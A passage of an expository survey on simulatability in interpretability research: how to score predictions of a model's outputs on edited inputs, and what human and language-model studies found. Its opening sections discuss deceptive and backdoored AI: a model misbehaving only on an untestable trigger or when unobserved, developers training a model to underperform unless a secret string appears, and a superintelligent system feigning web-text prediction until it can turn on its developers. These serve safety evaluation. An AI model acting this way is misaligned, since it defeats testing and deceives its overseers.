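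He saw why prediction was attractive as a test of understanding, since whether a model will one day turn against its developers is itself a question about what it will do in a new situation. His first objection was that a developer could make predictions by training a similar model and watching what it did, without anyone understanding more. A developer could also predict what a language model would do by getting good at predicting text from the web, since such models learn to continue text.

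He also doubted that success on testable cases would carry over to the cases that matter, some of which can't be tested at all. Suppose a model behaved badly only when shown the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when he was writing. No tester could produce the input that would reveal the bad behavior. A real model would presumably respond to more ordinary evidence that it was no longer being watched, but testers might find that evidence equally hard to fake.

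In a follow-up comment, Hubinger added that a good test should give guarantees about the worst case and should not depend on a narrow set of inputs. Suppose a dishonest programmer at the lender adds a rule that approves anyone whose income is entered as 31.4159. An officer who knows only the official formula will still predict almost every application correctly, so her average accuracy will be excellent, but she will miss the rule, which the lender most needs to know about. Hubinger had a similar worry about causal scrubbing, a method for checking explanations of a network's internal parts, because its results also depend on a chosen set of inputs. However, worst-case guarantees are much harder to obtain than averages, and for large networks nobody knows how to get them for the behaviour he cared about.

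A few months later, Turner (2023), in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, proposed the kind of test Hubinger had criticised. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The government would supply a varied set of new prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developers would have to predict the model's next-token probabilities without running it. They could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems equally well. They would pass if the average error in their predicted log-probabilities across the prompts stayed below a fixed limit.

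The proposal, which combines a limit on resources with a wide range of inputs, is extremely strict. Turner thought that even a two-layer language model with 6.3 million weights probably could not meet it without serious effort. Turner argued that developers would still want a model they could simulate by hand, because working through a few hundred predictions could win them approval for millions of uses. Requiring predictability would make AI less useful, though. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that people often use AI to get original outputs they could not have anticipated.

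Readers soon found ways to cheat on the test. A developer could train the model to act stupid unless the prompt began with a secret string, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. A developer could also learn to predict each small step of the model's arithmetic, call each step a permitted helper, and combine the steps. Turner wanted the rule to cover combinations of helpers too. Another reader noticed that a developer could pass by correctly predicting that the model would do harm. Turner agreed that the test was meant to show that a model was predictable, not that it was safe.

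The average in the passing rule also has the weakness Hubinger described. With 300 prompts, a developer who underestimates the probability of one token by a factor of a thousand makes an error of 6.9 in natural logarithms, which adds only 0.023 to the average.

Hubinger replied to the proposal with a thought experiment about a superintelligent system that has a goal of its own and predicts web text only because this serves the goal for now. Someone could predict its outputs well by assuming only that it is an excellent predictor of web text. This would work until the system detected an opportunity to act against its developers, and the predictions would then become useless.

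Turner accepted that passing the test would not be enough to show that a model was safe, and removed the word "sufficient" from the proposal. He also conceded that many different algorithms could produce the same 200 sets of probabilities, within the permitted error. Hubinger had granted from the start that people eventually care about predictions, and in his thought experiment a developer could predict the system well for as long as it kept up the pretence. They still disagreed about how much precise prediction reveals. Turner expected that developers could reduce the error to some level by knowing the statistics of web text, but would have to learn how the model worked inside to reduce it further. To make the test harder to pass without this knowledge, he suggested asking what the model would do after someone had edited its activations.

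Neither had evidence on where that level might be, and it probably depends on the model. Turner withdrew the proposal in March 2024 for a different reason. He no longer believed that models would pretend to share their developers' aims. Hubinger's objection to averages doesn't depend on such pretence, since the lender's hidden rule has no aims.

### Understanding without correct answers

Suppose a rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drops the digit before the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.718281…, it gives 0.18281…, then 0.8281…. The rule is easy to understand, but someone who knows the starting number to only six decimal places cannot predict the number after six steps, because all the known digits are gone by then. Weather forecasters have the same problem, since small measurement errors grow until the forecast is worthless.

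The person can still answer many other what-if questions. If the starting number were a millionth larger, the difference would grow tenfold at each step. If the rule multiplied by two, errors would grow more slowly. Over many random starting numbers, the average result is about a half. So the natural solution is to accept answers about directions, rates and averages, as Gao and Ganguli do for the flow of fluids. But such answers are easier to get right by luck or general knowledge, and they don't help someone who needs to know one particular outcome.

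For a trained network, the predictor usually knows the exact input, so imprecise measurement is not the main obstacle. A commenter on Turner's proposal raised a deeper one, computational irreducibility. Some processes may have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they do is to run them. If parts of large networks are like this, the ban on running the model that excludes the clerk would also exclude a researcher who knew everything a person could know about the network. Testers would then have to choose questions for which they had some reason to think a shortcut exists.

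A student might understand the training code but not the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording held that we best understand networks through their architecture (the arrangement of the units), their loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and their learning rule. If this is real understanding of the network, it doesn't require predicting the network's individual outputs.

But they argued for the recipe partly because of what people can do with it. Someone who has only the weights can do little beyond using the network for its existing task, whereas someone who knows the recipe can change it, reuse it and anticipate some of the results. The student knows, for instance, that the network won't learn to label cats without pictures of cats. That answers a what-if question about training, so the case seems meant more as a reason to include such questions in the criterion than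 as an escape from it. Hubinger similarly wondered whether developers could show understanding by removing a behaviour purely through deleting training data.

The work here is mostly in checking the answers, because checking one about different training can take a whole new training run. Knowing how a model was trained also leaves large gaps in understanding it. He and colleagues give the example of language models that pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers have argued that one type of internal component accounts for most of this ability, but they did not explain why training produces so many of these components. Similarly, an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her will learn little from the code that fitted the lender's formula.

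### Accounts that are useful but false

Some explanations give wrong answers by design. LIME, a widely used method, explains a single decision by making many altered versions of the input, running the original model on each, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results, with the most weight on the versions closest to the original input. Like other surrogates, the formula sometimes gives a different answer from the original model, and it works quite differently from a neural network. For these reasons, critics have called such explanations "fool's gold" that provides only "ersatz understanding".

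Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that scientists routinely gain understanding from false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects for this and is more accurate, but students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours using a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide how returning favours pays off in the long run.

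A false model can also simply be wrong. Fleisher lists three features that suggest a falsehood is a useful idealisation, provided that the model also predicts well: the falsehood makes the model simpler, marks factors that make no difference, and directs attention to the pattern people are interested in. Under the version of the lender's formula that forgives the first missed payment, an applicant with an income of 30 and no missed payments scores 0.2. Someone who tries small changes to her application might conclude, "You need an income of 25, and missed payments don't matter." This is simpler than the real rule, marks one missed payment as making no difference, and focuses on changes that might well happen to her. But it is false, because with three missed payments she would score −0.8.

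If the criterion required every answer to be right, she would wrongly count as having learned nothing. Judging an account only within a stated range avoids this and fits the idea that understanding comes in degrees. But someone then has to find the range and tell her about it. Physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down, but a simple formula fitted around one input to a network may fail in places nobody has checked. Fleisher admits that different methods often disagree about which features mattered for the same decision, and that adversaries can fool some of the methods. His argument shows that a strictly false account can bring understanding, but whether a particular one does has to be tested.

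Chirimuuta goes further and argues that in some areas of neuroscience, scientists have to give up understanding to get better predictions. One example is devices that read signals from the brain's motor cortex to move a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers used a method that assigns each neuron a preferred direction and adds up the directions, weighted by how fast each neuron fires. The method relies on false assumptions about how the neurons' firing varies with direction and how evenly their preferences are spread. But people can use it to work out that if the "down" neuron fires strongly and the "left" neuron moderately, the arm should move down and slightly to the left. Neural networks later produced faster and more accurate movements, but their builders can't make even rough predictions like this without running them.

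Chirimuuta expects this trade-off to remain even as the tools for analysing networks improve. On this view, the older models are easy to understand because they don't match the very complicated function that the networks match in order to predict well. The claim is about models of what neurons compute and may not apply to other fields.

The network's predictions are different from those the scientist can make herself. With the old method, she can answer many questions roughly in her head, while the network lets her answer more questions, and more accurately, but only by running it. By the counterfactual criterion, whether the old method or the network gives her better understanding depends on whether the test lets her use a computer. If it doesn't, the criterion is consistent with the better predictor bringing less understanding.

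## How to measure prediction of a model's output on changed inputs

Predictions about changed inputs are the easiest to test. Testers change some inputs, ask a predictor what the model will output, run the model and count the correct predictions. The count is harder to interpret, partly because researchers use the word "simulatability" for several different things.

### Stepping through a model and predicting it

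In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) used the word for a property of the model itself. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the weights and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. The lender's formula easily meets this definition. Lipton noted that a model can be large and still require little work to compute one output. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have over a million end points, but a person can work out any one output in 20 steps. In Lipton's view, no type of model is inherently simulatable, since a linear formula with enough terms can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

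Every large network fails this test, so we can't use it to tell a good explanation of such a network from a bad one. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tasks that avoid this problem. In forward simulation, people get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also get the output, and say what must change for the model to give a different one.

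For the lender, a forward question is "Income 30, one missed payment: approved or refused?" The counterfactual question is what could have got this applicant the loan, and "an income of 37.5" and "no missed payment" are both correct answers. Because open answers like these take a lot of effort to collect, Hase and Bansal (2020) reversed the counterfactual task in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Testers edit the input and people predict the output, as in "With an income of 35, would the lender approve?" Later researchers have mostly done the same, and counterfactual simulatability now usually means how well an explanation helps people predict the output for an edited input. A refused applicant would probably still rather have the answer to the original question.

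### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures for language models that explain their answers in words. A model receives an input x and produces an output o(x) and an explanation. A person reads all three and tries to infer the model's output on another input x′. This inference is h(x′). If the model explains an answer with "Omnivores can use chopsticks", the reader can infer that it would say yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" If the explanation is "Omnivores can eat meat", the reader can't infer the model's answer to that question, and Chen and colleagues call the question unsimulatable.

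Let C* be the set of changed inputs for which the reader can infer an output. Precision is the share of these inferences that are right:

precision = (number of x′ in C* for which h(x′) = o(x′)) / (number of x′ in C*)

For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and gave the explanation that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also answer that pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered that it is not. If the reader drew four other inferences and all were right, the precision would be 4/5, or 0.8.

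Generality measures how varied the inputs in C* are:

generality = 1 − (average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different inputs in C*)

Here α measures how similar two questions are. Chen and colleagues tried three measures. The simplest ignores common words like "can" and divides the number of words the two questions share by the total number of different words in the pair. "Can pigs use chopsticks?" and "Can bears use chopsticks?" share two words out of four, so a set with only these two questions has a generality of 0.5.

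Both numbers are necessary because precision is measured only on inputs where the explanation lets people predict the output. The rule "With one missed payment, the applicant needs 37.5" has perfect precision, but it doesn't cover applicants with two missed payments. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures. Hase and Bansal dealt with narrow explanations differently. They made people answer every question, so an explanation that rarely applies earns few points.

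Readers can disagree about what follows from an explanation. For example, one model compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to explain why a monkey wouldn't outlive a person. Annotators disagreed about whether they could infer from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Chen and colleagues therefore asked annotators whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and let them fill gaps with ordinary knowledge. To check that precision is lower for bad explanations, they also made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

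### The gain from an explanation

To find the uplift from an explanation, testers need to compare how well the same predictor does with and without it, because precision can be high even when the explanation didn't help. For example, anyone can guess that the lender will refuse someone with no income and five missed payments. Hase and Bansal had people predict a model's outputs, then gave them explanations and had them predict the same outputs again.

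Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call the difference in accuracy the simulatability gain. Because a predictor who starts at 90% can gain at most ten percentage points, they also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor guesses the model's output on 20 changed loan applications and gets 12 right without an explanation and 16 right with it. Accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8, a gain of 0.2. The largest possible gain was 0.4, so the normalised gain is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which means that errors fell by half, from eight to four. A better predictor who went from 16 right to 18 would also have a normalised gain of 0.5.

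A normalised gain of 1 means that no errors remain, 0 means that the explanation did not help, and a negative value means that it made predictions worse. The scale becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. If the baseline is 19 out of 20 correct, one more correct answer gives a gain of 1, and two fewer give −2.

Four fewer errors may also be the net result of six corrections and two new mistakes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives an example of such a mistake. One language model had to predict how another would answer a question about who was thought to have killed the Mongol ruler Tugh Temür. At first it correctly predicted "El Temür", but after reading the other model's reasoning about a related question, it wrongly predicted that the other model would find no answer in the text. In a test this short, the improvement could also be luck. If four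 answers changed and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, all four would improve one time in 16.

The size of the gain depends on what the predictor sees in the baseline. Mayne and colleagues normally include the original question and the model's answer to it. With that baseline, the smallest of the 18 models they tested had the least helpful explanations. But when they left both out of the baseline, the same model had the highest gain in its family. The model gave almost the same answer to every question, so a predictor could learn a lot from one answer, even without an explanation.

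Even a perfect explanation may not bring the normalised gain to 1, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for another. The actual tests gave about 0.35 for each, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

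All these measures are simplest when there are only a few possible outputs. If the model writes a summary, a predictor could get the content exactly right but word it differently. Hong and Roth, whose models answered in short phrases, gave partial credit for overlapping words. Chen and colleagues suggested mixing the real output with fakes and having the predictor pick it out, though the fakes would need careful design.

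### When most changes make no difference

If 18 of the 20 changes leave the lender's decision unchanged, someone who always answers "no change" scores 90% without knowing anything about the lender. This can easily happen in practice. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. They then tested whether a predictor could tell when a cue had changed the model's answer. The cues they kept for testing changed one model's answers 16% of the time, so always answering "no change" would have scored 84%.

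One remedy is to balance the test. Hase and Bansal chose edits that left the output unchanged half the time. They also made sure the model was wrong about the original inputs as often as it was right, because otherwise people could have predicted an accurate model quite well by working out the correct answers themselves.

Testers who want to keep the natural proportions can change the score instead. Hase and Potts used the G-mean:

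G-mean = √(share of actual changes predicted × share of non-changes predicted)

Always answering "no change" now scores √(0 × 1) = 0. A predictor who spots both real changes and wrongly expects a change in three of the other 18 cases has an accuracy of only 85% but a G-mean of √(1 × 15/18), or about 0.91. With only two real changes, though, missing one would lower the G-mean to 0.65.

Predictors who give probabilities can be scored by how often they give a higher probability of change to a randomly chosen edit that changed the model's behaviour than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for anyone who gives the same probability every time. *Would this change your answer?* reports it alongside accuracy. In that study, the model answers each prompt many times, so an edit counts as changing a behaviour if it moves the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage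 points, and as not changing it if it moves the frequency by 15 points or less. The study leaves out edits in between, which makes the correct answers clearer but removes some of the hardest questions.

Predictors can also expect the output to change too often. The five language models that Mayne and colleagues used as predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the output stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Some of the gain may therefore have come from making the predictors less likely to expect any change, rather than from telling them which input changes mattered.

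### Explanations that give away the answer

The explanation "The lender refused because the score was below zero" includes the decision, so a reader asked to predict the decision on that same application can get it right without learning anything about how the lender scores people. Hase, Zhang and colleagues call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). They counted an explanation as leaking if a language model could work out the output from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85% of the human-written explanations for one set of questions leaked, and about 97% for another.

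Hase and colleagues did not think leakage made an explanation bad, and throwing out every leaking explanation would have left them with very few. Instead, they calculated the gain separately for the two groups and averaged the results:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others)

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 50 points, while the other 20 don't raise it at all. The ordinary gain is 40 points, but the adjusted score is 25 because it gives the two groups equal weight. This also means that a few lucky guesses among the 20 can noticeably move the score.

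Asking about changed inputs avoids most leakage, because an explanation of one decision seldom states what the model would decide on a different input. An explanation can still give away the answer if it describes the same change as the question, as in "With an income of 37.5, you would have got the loan." Tools can also give away answers, so *Would this change your answer?* lets some predictors read the model's activations but not edit its prompt or activations, because editing them would come close to running the experiment.

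### Choosing the changed inputs

An evaluator can make the refused applicant's explanation look useless by asking about incomes of 5 and 150, because most people will get these right without it. Asking about incomes of 37 and 38 would make an explanation that mentions the threshold look excellent.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, kept the explanations the same and compared several ways of changing the questions. Without explanations, the stronger of their two predictor models was most accurate on questions changed by adding background facts. It got 62.7% of these right, which left little room for explanations to help. Across all types of change, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger one. A gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions and which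 predictor were used.

For some of their experiments, Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer, so the predictor had to rely on the model's reasoning. This suits their purpose of training a model to explain itself, but explanations would probably help less with ordinary questions.

Mayne and colleagues describe three ways to choose badly:

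- Changing one feature at a time misses how features combine.
- Automatic edits can produce nonsense, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.
- Changes that go too far test something else. A model that says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea has explained how it compares weights, but nobody can use this to predict its answer about a pea and a dollar bill without knowing what it thinks a dollar bill weighs.

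They therefore used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. When they allowed more differences, the normalised gain fell. One would expect this if explanations mostly describe how a model treats similar cases.

Testers may also want to remove bad questions. *Would this change your answer?* filters out edits that change several things at once, and changes in behaviour that have no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording. These filters could favour the explanations being tested, so the paper also reports results without them. Its main conclusions stay the same.

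Chen and colleagues think a model's users and developers should decide which changed inputs matter to them. The lender could sensibly choose a sample of real applications, but that sample would almost certainly miss the dishonest programmer's rule about incomes of 31.4159. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average like theirs may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

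### Simulatability and faithfulness

A faithful explanation identifies what caused the model's output. Researchers often test this by checking whether a computer program can recover the outputs from the explanations. Chen and colleagues describe simulatability as a special case in which the predictor must be a person. The full list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, because a computer can use it to reproduce every output, but people can't predict much from it.

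A low score on a simulation test can mean that the explanation is false or that the predictor could not use it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats these tests as evidence about both faithfulness and intelligibility. To tell the two apart, testers could give the same explanation to a more capable predictor. If that predictor does well, the explanation contained useful information that the first predictor missed.

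A high score does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. An explanation that attributes the decisions to the lender's red stamps would predict every decision in the records, even though the model does not use the stamps. Only a test that adds or removes stamps would reveal the mistake.

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. But a helpful explanation isn't necessarily faithful, so they also tested replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Most of the benefit remained. For the GPT-5 models, for example, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The other model may have reasoned in a similar way, or its explanation may have contained general information about the task that would help predict any competent model.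 The 4.2-point drop is better evidence that the models' own explanations revealed something specific to those models.

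## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

An explanation could help a loan officer predict what the lender's software will decide, make her feel that she understands it, or help her make better loans. Experiments have often found one of these benefits without the others. Human studies from 2025 and 2026 have added detail to this finding more than they have changed it.

### Predicting the model

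Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first tests to isolate how much explanations help people predict a model. They asked 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In one version, students studied 16 examples of a network's outputs, predicted its outputs on new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then made their predictions again. In the other version, they predicted the output for an edited input before and after seeing an explanation of the output for the original.

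Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on income records. The table shows how their accuracy changed with explanations, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for a few important features) | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
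| Anchor (a condition that nearly guarantees the output) | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype (the most similar stored example) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary (edits that reverse the output) | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite (a combination of the four) | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

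Only two of the 20 gains, LIME on income records and Prototype on edited inputs, are larger than their margins of error. Even if no method worked, about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance, so the evidence for these two is not strong. But the margins are too wide to rule out useful gains from the other methods.

Some explanations failed because they did not apply to the changed input. One network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output after "teary" replaced that word. The output switched to negative, and only seven of 13 answers were right.

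Another approach is to show people the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, that used linear models to estimate apartment prices in New York. Each participant got a model with either two or eight features and either saw its formula or did not. The two-feature formula adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same price estimates, so only the presentation differed.

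In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even the people who saw no formula. The result was the same with 750 new people after the researchers divided all the prices by ten. A linear formula with eight terms can evidently be too long to help people, at least when they have little time and no training.

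Those participants had the two-feature formula in front of them, so they may have succeeded partly by doing the arithmetic. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, took the explanations away before testing people. They recruited 1,150 people online to predict the outputs of image classifiers. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. While studying, some also saw attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Each person saw at most one kind of map, because people who repeat a test may improve through practice.

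Colin and colleagues used three tasks:

- A classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass.
- A classifier that sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart.
- A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

For the dogs and the foxes, the classifier was wrong on half of the images, so people could not do well just by recognising the animal. These are the average percentages of correct predictions over the three tests, for three of the six mapping methods:

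| Map shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Eye-catching regions, unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM, which highlights broad patches, raised accuracy by about 21 points when the clue was the background. Saliency, which marks single pixels, had no clear effect on that task but was among the best methods for leaves. None of the six methods helped with foxes. The map unrelated to the classifier did not significantly help with any task, so the gains did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

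Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps show people where to look but not what to look for. Someone who sees a highlight on the snow behind a dog can guess the model's rule, but a highlight on a fox's ear could mean that the ear's length, shape or colour matters. They support this with the finding that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, though the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. They also found that standard computer tests of how faithful a map is did not predict how much it helped people.

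In 2023, psychologists in Dublin tested whether the wording of explanations matters. Their 177 participants saw 16 decisions by an app and then predicted its decisions in 16 new cases. Some participants saw the app judge whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving, while others saw the same cases labelled with the names of unfamiliar chemical measurements. Half the explanations were counterfactual, such as "Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more", and half were causal, such as "Zoe was under the limit because she had drunk little".

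The wording made no significant difference to accuracy, which averaged 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. Each explanation gave only the direction of one factor's effect, and all the cases were close to the limit. A loan officer who knew only that income helps and missed payments hurt would also struggle with borderline applicants. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either wording helped.

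A follow-up with 184 people reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less would put someone over the limit. Accuracy for alcohol fell to 42%. Someone who ignored the app and scored 66% the first time from what they knew about alcohol would score 34% on the reversed version. People therefore seem to have learned a little about the app but relied mostly on what they already believed.

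### Feeling that one understands

The people in Dublin rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted no better with them. This preference may depend on the setting. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a loan-decision experiment in which people given counterfactual explanations said they understood the AI's information less well than people given no explanation.

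Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The students gave Composite some of the highest ratings, but it did not clearly help them predict the model's outputs. Higher ratings also did not predict more correct answers. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with anything from 2.9 percentage points lower accuracy to 5.2 points higher. A modest relationship is still possible, but choosing an explanation method by asking people which one they like would be risky.

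More recent studies have found similar gaps. When Hong and Roth gave 28 people a language model's explanations of its answers, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy in predicting its other answers rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their ratings of trust by 0.26. Trust rose more in people whose rated understanding rose more. If a fluent but useless explanation can also raise rated understanding, it may raise trust too.

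Even if explanations make people too confident overall, people can still have some sense of which of their answers are right. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a test in which people picked the species that a classifier would assign to a photograph of a bird. With the paper's own explanation method, their average confidence on a four-point scale was 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones.

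### Making better decisions

In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants predicted a model's estimate of an apartment's price, saw the actual estimate, and then estimated the price themselves. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. People who saw the formula of a two-feature model followed its estimates no more closely than people whose eight-feature model had a hidden formula, although in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

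The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formulas add $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, whatever the number of bedrooms, so the estimate was far too high. In each of the first two experiments, people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

This effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which 999 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formulas had distracted people from the odd layout. In a fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants about unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again made smaller corrections. With it, people made larger corrections on average whether or not they saw the formula, and seeing the formula no longer made a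 significant difference. This supports their explanation and offers a simple remedy. However, all four experiments used lay people and one kind of model.

Professionals may do better, since they know the subject and have a reason to pay attention. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, on 3,735 reviews of cases such as financial transactions and credit applications. It compared eight versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a model's output among the input features. A feature's share is roughly how much the output changes when the model is given its value, averaged over the different orders in which the features could be given.

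Suppose the average applicant has an income of 35 and half a missed payment, which gives a score of 0.15 under the lender's formula. The refused applicant's income of 30 contributes 0.04 × (30 − 35) = −0.2, and the missed payment contributes −0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.25, so the applicant's score is −0.3. An analyst who sees only these two contributions knows that both factors lowered the applicant's score. She can't tell how much more income the applicant would need, because she doesn't know which income the −0.2 is measured from.

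None of the eight versions significantly improved the accuracy of people's decisions over having no explanation. The largest estimated improvement was a 19% increase in the odds of a correct decision, well within the margin of error. Three versions increased the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%, but the version people rated clearest had no significant effect on confidence. With 37 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, and none of the participants were asked to predict the model.

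The Dublin researchers also asked 173 new participants to imagine that the alcohol or chemical cases were about themselves, and to decide whether to drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions agreed with the app's slightly more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones, but not consistently. Counterfactual explanations did better on eight of the 16 cases, causal ones on six, and there was little difference on two.

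### Language models in place of people

Researchers increasingly use language models as predictors because experiments with people are expensive, although Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. In May 2026, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues carried out such a study, *Quality Without Usefulness*, with the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges and no human participants. The same models also wrote the explanations, which turned Shapley values into prose.

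Lukassen and colleagues collected 2,730 judgments in five experiments on explanations of a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Only one experiment asked a what-if question about the program. The researchers changed the three most influential inputs, and the judges said whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. They were right 53.3% of the time with the Shapley values alone and 57.9% of the time when they also had the written explanation. The difference was not significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a modest loss to a considerable gain.

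In three other experiments, judges estimated how far off a forecast was, and written explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy either. One of these experiments included explanations written for a different week. Judges were about as confident with these (3.90 out of 5) as with the right ones (3.95), compared with 3.81 with no explanation. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. This is plausible, but the rise with the wrong explanations just missed statistical significance, and in another of the experiments even the right ones had no significant effect of their own on confidence.

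The clearest result was that written explanations made the judges less likely to notice unreliable forecasts. In the fifth experiment, the researchers corrupted the record of past electricity use so that the forecasts became unreliable. The judges noticed this in 30% of cases without written explanations and in only 15% with them. The explanations gave plausible reasons for the misleading numbers instead of mentioning that they were odd for the season.

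People might be more or less easily misled than these judges. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) also gives a specific reason to doubt language models as substitutes for people. In its experiments, several language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers on cases that the classifier got wrong half the time. On several datasets, a language model that knew only the task and the class names predicted the classifier's output correctly more than 70% of the time, and explanations changed few of its predictions. It seems to have mostly classified the text itself. When the researchers hid the class names, the best "explanation" simply revealed them. A small gain in such a test may therefore mean that the predictor ignored the explanation, and a large gain may mean that the explanation leaked the answer.

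### What the separation means for the criterion

The apartment experiments suggest that people can understand a model and still miss its mistakes. People who saw the two-feature formula could work out that a third bathroom would add $350,000 to the model's estimate. They overlooked that buyers would not pay so much for it, which is a fact about the housing market, not the model. Many of those with a hidden formula apparently assumed that the model allowed for odd layouts, and so predicted lower estimates than it gave. This error may have helped them get closer to the right price. By the counterfactual criterion, they understood the model less well than those who saw the formula, which seems correct.

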